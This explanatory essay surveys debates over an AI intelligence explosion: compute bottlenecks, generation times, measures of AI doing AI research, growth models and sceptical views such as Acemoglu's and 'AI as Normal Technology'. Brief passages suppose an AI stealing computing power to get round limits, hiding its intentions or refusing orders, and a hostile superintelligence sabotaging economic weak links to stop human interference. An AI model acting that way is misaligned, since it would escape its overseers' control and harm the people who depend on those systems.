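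That calculation assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips and labour matter equally at the start, and AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the number of chips stays the same. Research output almost doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, rises 32-fold if it is 1, and rises 266-fold if it is 2. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Tadepalli reports that the estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution. We therefore can't say whether a thousand times as many researchers would make a modest or an enormous difference.

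Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and that training a new system from scratch takes months, but they think both problems may be avoidable. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper in the past, so the obstacles might shrink as the loop proceeds. Many AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. This reply is weaker if most improvements show up only at large scale, as the retraining results suggest, because researchers would then need big experiments to find them.

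Yudkowsky argues more generally that a capable AI would look for ways around whatever held it back, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push out a control rod. The AI could buy or steal computing power, for example, which might help a great deal at first. But once it had all the chips in the world, it would have to wait for factories to make more.

There is also a slower hardware loop, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the software loop. People who expect the hardware loop and robots to matter most tend to predict an acceleration over five to twenty years, while those who emphasize software tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months. Few in either group still expect superintelligence to arrive overnight.

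### How long each round takes

A better estimate of the returns wouldn't settle the matter either. In Jones's equation, growth that keeps accelerating with A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on the equation's form. If software improves at a speed f(A), the time it takes to climb from its present level A₀ to infinity is

T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

Each small increase in A takes an amount of time equal to its size divided by f(A), and the integral adds up these times. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate still rises forever, but the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. Similarly, A could grow by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, without ever reaching infinity.

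The integral covers every level that A will ever reach, but researchers can measure f(A) only at the levels reached so far. A fast stretch later could make up for a slow one now, and progress that looks explosive now could slow down. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but the data behind the estimates mostly come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

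However, takeoff could be abrupt without a singularity. A millionfold improvement in software within a year would be abrupt enough for most purposes, even if progress then stopped. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year, with many of the same dangers. His result is therefore more a warning about what the estimates can prove than a reason to expect slow progress.

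Ord's other objection concerns delay, which made such a difference in Fermi's pile. Jones's equation assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. In reality, a person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, there can be no singularity, because A can increase only a finite number of times before any given date, and by a finite amount each time.

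In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of what a singularity would require. Suppose AIs doing computer research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, they would complete infinitely many in four years. On the last day, they would have to design, manufacture and install each new generation of chips in half a day or less.

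Generation times vary widely. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop, a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over research from people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. This might happen well short of the limits of intelligence, for instance because neural networks or the available training data could not support further progress.

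How abrupt such a takeoff is depends heavily on the shortest possible generation time. In the example where each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting from 12 months, the fifth doubling would take about three weeks. If no generation can take less than a month or more than double A, growth stops accelerating at one doubling a month, which is still 4,096-fold a year. If no generation can take less than a year, A continues to double annually. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which outsiders currently have to guess.

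### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies already use their systems for a lot of their research work. Willison (2026) discusses a report from OpenAI on how coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have changed its researchers' daily work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

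The most detailed published measure is Anthropic's. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, 2026) divides the company's research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the time staff spend on it, and rates how far AI has taken it over. By this measure, Claude, Anthropic's AI, led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the categories or the scores.

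Even at face value, 26 percent is too small a share to transform the pace of research. If AI did that share instantly and nothing could substitute for the other 74 percent, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. With the easier substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 2.2 times, but reaching it would take unlimited computing power. As expected from these limits, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

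The same arithmetic makes that finding less reassuring. When no task can replace another, automating half the work can at most double the speed of research. At 90 percent the limit is ten times, and at 99 percent it is a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, so a modest speed-up today could be followed by a very large one later, or the last 10 percent of the work could take decades to automate.

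Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, doubts that an explosion has begun and sees OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, higher scores on other tests may not carry over to the research that drives the feedback loop. This is evidence against a strong loop now, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all of that research.

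Tom Cunningham and eight other economists model the feedback loop from AI to AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of them summarize the paper in a note published by METR (2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any such feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. The most uncertain part of their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, and AI becoming good at research and little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They describe their numerical estimates as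 a very loose first draft, and ask AI companies to publish more of the data that would improve them.

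## What do growth models predict, and where do they stop applying?

In growth theory, a jump in AI capability can raise output by automating the production of goods and services or by automating the research that finds better ways to produce them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of both in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They conclude that automating production would probably raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, whereas automating only research might not.

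### When machines replace labour

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. A simple one for today's economy is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is now the general level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and labour in rich countries. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent, because each worker already has most of the equipment they can use. These diminishing returns are the reason that investment alone can't keep an economy growing. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker about 2 percent more productive every year.

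If machines can do everything that workers do, output becomes roughly A × K, and doubling the number of machines doubles output. A then measures how much new capital a unit of capital could make in a year. Capital grows at the rate

s × A − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose that each year people reinvest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out. If machines produce 40 percent of their own value each year, which is about the ratio of output to capital today, the economy grows by 3 percent. To grow by 30 percent, it needs machines that produce 175 percent of their own value each year, which means they pay for themselves in about seven months. Replacing labour therefore removes the obstacle to explosive growth, but it isn't enough without something else to speed growth up, such as very cheap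 machines.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy without technological progress. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than 150,000 × s^(10/7) dollars, where s is the saving rate. With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Their figure for the actual cost is almost exactly the same, based on the price of AI chips and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second.

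That calculation shows that explosive growth is possible, but not that it is likely. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of respectable estimates, an artificial worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income for growth to explode. The figure also leaves out the cost of a robot body, and an industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000. On the other hand, chips keep getting cheaper, and AI software might eventually need less computing power than a brain.

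If technology improves as well, A rises and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek describe robots whose number doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Under the usual assumptions about savers, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop this acceleration. People might save less as they became richer, but the return on saving would also be rising.

The effect on wages is much less clear. In most of these models labour's share of income falls towards zero, but a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a good wage. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, adding more robots doesn't change wages. If people remain even slightly different from robots, wages rise because people are scarce relative to robots. Wages can also fall, for instance if robots are such a good investment that owners stop buying the equipment that made human workers productive. Trammell and Korinek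 think little can be determined from theory about which of these would happen, so even someone certain of explosive growth couldn't forecast wages from theory.

In a model where natural resources receive a constant share of income, they stop growth from accelerating forever but don't keep it slow. Trammell and Korinek report that this share is less than 5 percent. The growth rate of output in the model equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 33 percent, technology that improves by 1 percent a year produces growth of 1.5 percent. If automation raises capital's share to 95 percent, the same technology produces growth of 20 percent.

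People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, which leaves a lot of room for growth at today's rates. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, however, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 33 years, so the limit would matter within a working lifetime.

### When machines also do research

Jones's equation for research also applies to the whole economy, where the returns are lower than in AI software. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about 1/3, so in the long run technology grows about a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.33 percent.

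If machines do all the research while people are still essential for producing goods, long-run technology growth rises to half the rate of population growth, or 0.5 percent a year. It rises so little because the research machines are part of output, and the human workforce limits output.

The first years could be very different from the long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many as there are human researchers worldwide, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore multiply for years before the shortage of production workers slowed it. In that time, the virtual researchers might invent robots that would end the shortage.

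When machines do both kinds of work, growth accelerates without limit if

capital's share of production + λ/β > 1.

With today's capital share of about 1/3 and returns to research of 1/3, the sum is 2/3, so automating research alone isn't enough. If machines also take over production and capital's share rises to 95 percent, the sum is 1.28. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition and calculate that a capital share of 68 percent would be enough. Explosive growth can therefore happen even with the steeply diminishing returns to research that economists observe, as long as investment can buy most of what production needs.

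Economists have suggested other factors that could slow growth. Some research has to happen in sequence because one experiment depends on the result of another, so adding researchers doesn't speed it up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to AI research. Competition may also slow growth. A company that pays for an invention earns profits from it only until a rival invents something better. If that happened within days, few investors would recover their costs, so they would stop funding research long before growth exploded.

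### What partial automation is worth

Machines may not be able to do every task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the standard model of this case, which Trammell and Korinek describe. In the model, output requires many essential tasks, and machines can do some of them. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, the same workforce can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and there is enough capital, output per person grows at a steady rate.

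The model helps explain why two centuries of automation haven't produced explosive growth. Tractors and computers replaced a huge amount of labour, but people moved to the tasks that remained, and those tasks limited total output. The economy switches to the self-reproducing capital described above only when machines can do every task.

How much the remaining tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose it is 0.5 and that AI makes some tasks, which account for 30 percent of the economy, m times as productive. If the output of all other tasks stays the same, then

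new output / old output = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/m).

Similarly, if you spend 30 percent of your travel time on a train and the train becomes ten times faster, the journey takes 73 percent as long. With m = 10, output likewise rises by 37 percent, since 1/0.73 is about 1.37. Even if the automated tasks become infinitely productive, output rises by only 43 percent, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. If those tasks make up 90 percent of the economy, infinite productivity raises output tenfold.

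*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula for infinite productivity. If AI automates a share s of the economy and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
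| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by only 2 percent or so. If the elasticity is 1 or more, infinite productivity in any task, however small, would make output infinite. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this elasticity, which economists have measured only within a fairly wide range.

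The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and equipment freed by AI move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks then gives the other 10 percent ten times the resources, and output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. After an abrupt takeoff, the tenfold figure is probably a better guide to the first months, because accountants can't quickly retrain as electricians. The 100-fold figure might apply some years later.

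Both figures also treat machines as infinitely productive at the tasks they take over. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than there are people in the American workforce. The amount of hardware has grown quickly since then, but a superintelligence that arrived tomorrow would still have a finite number of chips.

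### How fast do the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links", and they try to measure how quickly automation has removed them. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each task was in each period. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

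They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. On this account, most economic growth has come from shifting tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth since then (the growth in output not due to more capital and labour).

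Jones and Tonetti describe their use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation as "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also still changing. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the advantage at 5 points or more, while the March version has 3.

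For the future, they simulate an economy that automates both production and research, with an elasticity of 0.3. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years or so.

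In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it works better as a test than as a description of today's economy. It shows how much weak links would matter if automation became much faster, and even then they delay infinite growth for decades.

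The slow result is less secure than it looks. The long-run growth rate in the model is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from automation to new ideas and back. For private business, Jones and Tonetti get Φ = 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent implies that growth will eventually reach 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.9 the answer would be 9 percent, and from 1 upwards growth would explode. Nobody can measure Φ accurately enough to choose between these outcomes. What the model does support is that the approach to any of them is slow when automation proceeds at its past pace.

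Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, a new idea raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow through investment. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to 40 or more years of data will stay the same if AI makes scientists better at finding and combining earlier work.

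The objection about bottlenecks is good, but it can be overstated. Hospitals and schools have been expensive, labour-intensive bottlenecks for decades, despite the large reward for automating them. Coey also admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The critique gives good reasons to expect faster growth than Jones and Tonetti expect, but no way to tell how much faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) estimates growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones had presented at the time. The disagreement is mainly about how early automation happens and how tightly the remaining tasks constrain growth.

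An abrupt arrival of superintelligence would mainly change the pace of automation. Businesses have automated around 2 percent of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950. Suppose AI instead automated half of the remaining tasks each year. With plenty of machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, the standard task model implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold annually, even with bottlenecks. We can learn from past data how restrictive bottlenecks are while they last, but very little about how quickly a superintelligence could remove them.

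A superintelligence would take over many cognitive tasks almost at once, since by definition it does nearly all of them better than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under a fifth. They expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and calming a confused patient at night. Most of these need a body, so progress in robotics might determine when a modest boom became explosive.

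### Loops that reinforce one another

A feedback loop too weak to produce explosive growth by itself may still do so in combination with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, April 2026) models this with an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. This creates a technological loop in which, for example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more artificial software researchers. There is also an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

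As an invented example of how the loops add up, suppose that doubling the amount of AI research eventually leads to half a doubling in software efficiency and 0.3 of a doubling in chip efficiency. Together these increase the AI research that the same number of chips can do by 0.8 of a doubling, which leads to a further 0.64 of a doubling, and so on. Including the first doubling, the series adds up to five doublings, so AI research levels off at 32 times its original amount.

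Now suppose that each doubling of research also raises output by enough to pay for 0.3 of a doubling in the number of chips. This raises the total from 0.8 to 1.1, so each round is larger than the one before and the series never stops, even though each effect on its own is well below 1. An estimate below 1 for the returns to software research, like several of those that Tadepalli compares, would therefore not rule out explosive growth in the wider economy.

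Davidson and colleagues fit a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and other sectors are only 5 percent automated, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

That condition matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti would probably accept it, because growth in their own model also explodes once machines can do everything. The two papers seem to differ mostly on whether AI will take over tasks at the speed of past automation or much faster. The six-year figure also depends on recent trends in AI progress, so Ho and Whitfill's doubt about how much of that progress came from extra chips applies here too.

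Governments could also slow growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that they would prevent explosive growth, because any country that held back would forgo enormous wealth and perhaps military power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans. This precedent supports the claim that a technology will spread, but it is less relevant to whether a few governments could delay the first superintelligence, which might need a very large and visible data centre.

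After considering nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate, partly because it comes from applying economic models well outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

### What the models take for granted

Economists have tested growth models under conditions that include a human society. They rarely mention this condition in their models because they had no reason to expect machines to do without such a society, but a singularity-creating superintelligence could.

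Ownership is the first assumption that could fail. Capital grows in these models because people save part of their income and expect to keep the return. Trammell and Korinek derive the saving rate from how patient people are. If a superintelligence ignored property rights, nobody would have a reason to save, but machines could still build more machines. In the earlier example, machines that produced 40 percent of their own value a year gave growth of 3 percent, because people consumed four fifths of output. If a superintelligence reinvested 90 percent of output, the stock of machines would grow by 31 percent a year without any better technology. Growth could therefore be faster than the models predict, even though they would be wrong that capital's owners receive nearly all income.

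Competition would no longer slow growth either. Investors stop funding inventions that rivals will soon overtake, but a superintelligence without rivals wouldn't need to recover its costs.

The models also assume that human wants determine what is worth producing. Kindergartens are a weak link only because parents want their children looked after, and sport needs human players only because people enjoy watching them. If a superintelligence had no interest in people, it could stop providing both, and the bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's simulations would disappear without anyone automating the tasks. If it did care about people, they might keep doing some of these tasks indefinitely, and measured output might grow slowly even though everyone considered the world wonderful.

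Measured growth depends on whose consumption is counted. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that doubling the number of workers can double output without making anyone richer, because the new workers consume as much as they add. If AI systems consumed things for their own purposes, statisticians would have to decide whether to include that consumption. Leaving it out could make the figures show stagnation instead of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the figures that statistical agencies would publish under conditions at least as good as today's. Their even odds of explosive growth therefore cover only a future where something like a statistical agency still exists, or at least where its methods still make sense.

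Growth models also assume stable parameters, and Coey's objection is much stronger for a superintelligence. Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary changes, such as how many machines firms buy when wages rise by a few percent. A superintelligence might reorganize production so completely that an essential task is no longer needed. Email, for example, made many letters unnecessary without automating the postman's round. An elasticity estimated from how post offices used sorting machines would not have helped predict that.

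The most important assumption may be that AI will always be people's tool. The models treat AI as capital or additional labour, with no way for it to steal, hide its intentions or refuse an order. Trammell and Korinek mention in their conclusion that AI might end economic activity altogether, but their equations don't include that possibility.

Weak links make that omission more serious. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. His example is a malicious person who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

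With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula implies that losing software would reduce output far more than improving it would raise output. Making software infinitely productive adds 2 percent to output. If an attack instead cut the output of software to a hundredth of its present level, total output would fall to 1/(0.98 + 0.02 × 100), or about a third of what it was. A superintelligence that wanted to stop people from interfering would have reason to look for inputs like this. The same bottlenecks that lead economists to expect slow gains would make it easier for a hostile superintelligence to do harm quickly.

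Some parts of the models don't depend on people. Machines take time and energy to build more machines, whoever owns them, and some research results have to wait for experiments. The equation for the growth of capital would still apply to a superintelligence that wanted to expand, with its own choice of s and whatever A its engineering could achieve. But that equation only describes how fast a stock of machines could grow. To forecast GDP, wages or living standards from it, an economist also needs the models' assumptions about owners, consumers and control.

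### Infinite income before 2060

The faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti and the one by Davidson and colleagues both reach infinity at a definite date. Both solutions must stop being valid before then, and we can roughly estimate how long before.

Suppose output starts at 1 and follows the simplest curve that becomes infinite in six years, 6/(6 − t), where t is the time in years. (Davidson and colleagues' model is more complicated.) Output doubles for the first time after three years, then again after 18 months, nine months and four and a half months. The next doubling, from 16 to 32 times the starting level, would take a little over two months. An advanced chip factory now takes several years to build, and a superintelligence would have to cut that to weeks for the curve to stay accurate.

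The curve probably fails even sooner, because Ord's objection to instant feedback in AI research applies even more strongly to power stations and mines. Once the predicted growth is faster than these can be built, output depends on construction times, which aren't in the equation.

On this curve, output would reach eight times its starting level nine months before the date of infinite income. A model could be wrong about everything after that point and still have predicted the largest boom in history. It could also fail within the first year if AI, which it treats as capital, began to act for itself. The equation does not distinguish between these cases, so the date of infinite income should not be read as a forecast of what will happen on that day, or as evidence that the years before it will be ordinary.

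## Why do some expect limited, controllable AI and only a productivity boost?

Growth models treat AI as a tool that people own and direct. Many people expect companies to build limited AI systems, workers to use them, and output to grow somewhat faster than before. They have at least three different reasons for expecting this, which they don't always distinguish. Some believe superintelligence is impossible or very far off. Others think people could build it but won't, because nobody wants a machine that overrides orders. Still others expect AI to become extremely capable but the economy to absorb it slowly.

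Different events would refute these beliefs. If a company built a superintelligence next year, people who think it impossible would be wrong, but people who expect slow absorption might still be right. If output grew by 30 percent a year while every AI system stayed under its owner's control, only the belief in slow absorption would be wrong.

### A technology like electricity

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case against expecting superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, through people who decide where and how to use it. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

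Their main claim is that a more capable AI affects society only after a long chain of events. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates the stages with legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. A better model speeds up only the invention stage. Lawyers still have to learn the tool, and courts and insurers may have to change their rules. Such changes can take a very long time. Air traffic controllers still rely on mid-20th-century technology, although the consequences of not modernizing are well known.

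Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement. Part of their argument is that human ability comes from mastery of tools more than from biology, and that AI is one of those tools. Better AI therefore makes people more capable too, so a machine might never greatly exceed people who have good AI of their own.

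The comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because people may not improve on the tools they use. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but a person who overrules today's best programs usually makes the play worse. If the same thing happened in almost every kind of cognitive work, AI would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and people with tools would keep up only by following the tools' suggestions.

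Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think such teams are already nearly as accurate at forecasting as the randomness of events allows. They may be right about this and still be wrong about superintelligence, because a machine that forecasts no better than a good team could produce a million forecasts in the time the team takes to produce one.

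Those who expect limited AI don't think Good's loop of self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. This argument is convincing for drug trials, where patients have to take the drug and doctors have to wait, but less so for AI research, where many experiments run inside a data centre. It is therefore a better reason to expect slow economic effects than to think superintelligence is impossible.

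*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is like past technologies. The objection is fair, because a new kind of agent could also spread gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that their thesis concerns how AI affects society, whatever AI is. They say that neither the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's view of the thesis. Only evidence about adoption and control would count. This makes the thesis hard to refute with test scores, but less useful for predicting the effects of a machine that could affect society without anyone choosing to adopt it.

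"AI as Normal Technology" does not describe limited AI as a permanent state. It compares forecasting AI to forecasting at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers, and it says that what comes after the world it describes is unknown. People who consider superintelligence a century away also leave open what would happen when it arrived, since their claim is only about the date.

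### Acemoglu's calculation

The most widely quoted figure for a small boost comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024, the year he shared the Nobel prize in economics. The published version is Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which says roughly that

gain in productivity ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving.

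Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that more capital and labour don't explain. Suppose that bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of the economy and software cuts its cost by 10 percent. This frees workers and equipment worth 0.5 percent of output. In a competitive economy, an extra worker or machine adds about the same value everywhere, so an economist can estimate that output will rise by about 0.5 percent without knowing where the freed workers and equipment will go.

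Acemoglu's inputs produce a very small number. About 20 percent of the economy consists of tasks that AI could affect, and he expects 23 percent of these to be profitable to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of output. He puts the saving in labour costs at 27 percent, the average from two early experiments with AI assistants. Since labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, the total saving on them is 14.4 percent. Then

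0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes in productivity, because it treats the affected tasks' share of output as fixed. Suppose these tasks make up 20 percent of output. If they become 1 percent more productive, output rises by about 0.2 percent, however easily one task can replace another. If they become ten times as productive and workers stay in the same tasks, output rises by 22 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but by 180 percent if the tasks are perfect substitutes for everything else. The theorem can't be used to determine which figure is right, because the difference comes entirely from effects it ignores.

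Newspaper arguments often apply the theorem too broadly in this way. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, output would rise by only 20 percent. With the bottlenecks that economists usually assume, the gain would be about 11 percent. But both figures depend on the assumption that AI doubles productivity in a few industries and leaves the rest unchanged, which the arithmetic can't justify.

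Acemoglu's version of the formula also has a ceiling. Even if AI affected every task, automating all of them was profitable, and machine labour cost nothing, the formula would give a gain of 53.5 percent in ten years, or about 4.4 percent a year. Because the formula can't produce a larger gain, its results are weak evidence against one. This makes his paper a poor source on what a superintelligence would do, though it is no criticism of his forecast for the AI of 2024.

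*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the most important channels, such as the use of AI in research. According to the post, productivity growth could double if more fields of science relied on computing power. This is speculative, but leaving the possibility out is speculative too, and a higher growth rate would eventually outweigh any one-time saving on bookkeeping.

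Other economists have put different inputs into much the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute.

| | Tasks affected | Share of these that AI takes over | Cost saving on them | Productivity gain |
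|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in six years |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because they assume three times as many tasks, about twice the take-up and one and a half times the saving, and these differences multiply.

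Since 2024, the range of tasks AI can do appears to have grown much faster than its use. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of task AI can complete grows almost fiftyfold in two years, so AI can now do many tasks that it couldn't in 2024. About 70 percent of firms use AI, according to a survey of 6,000 executives by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, summarized in Princeton (2026). But the executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. They report little effect on productivity over the past three years but expect a large effect over the next three.

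If we double each of Acemoglu's figures for tasks, take-up and savings, the gain rises eightfold to about 5.3 percent over ten years. That would matter a great deal to a finance minister, but it is still only about half a percentage point a year.

### Services and tools

According to a participant in one online discussion, some people who think nobody will build a singularity-creating superintelligence expect at most an AI that, like a genie, acts only on the wishes people express. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

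Drexler expects AI to surpass people at every task, but he doesn't think this requires a single machine with goals of its own. He describes a large collection of services. One translates documents, another designs chips, and a third looks for flaws in the chip designs. Each works on a bounded task with limited time and computing power, then stops. Developing new AI services is itself a service, so AI can keep improving AI without any system rewriting itself. A city planning a bridge could ask one service for designs and another for criticism, and its council would still decide what to build.

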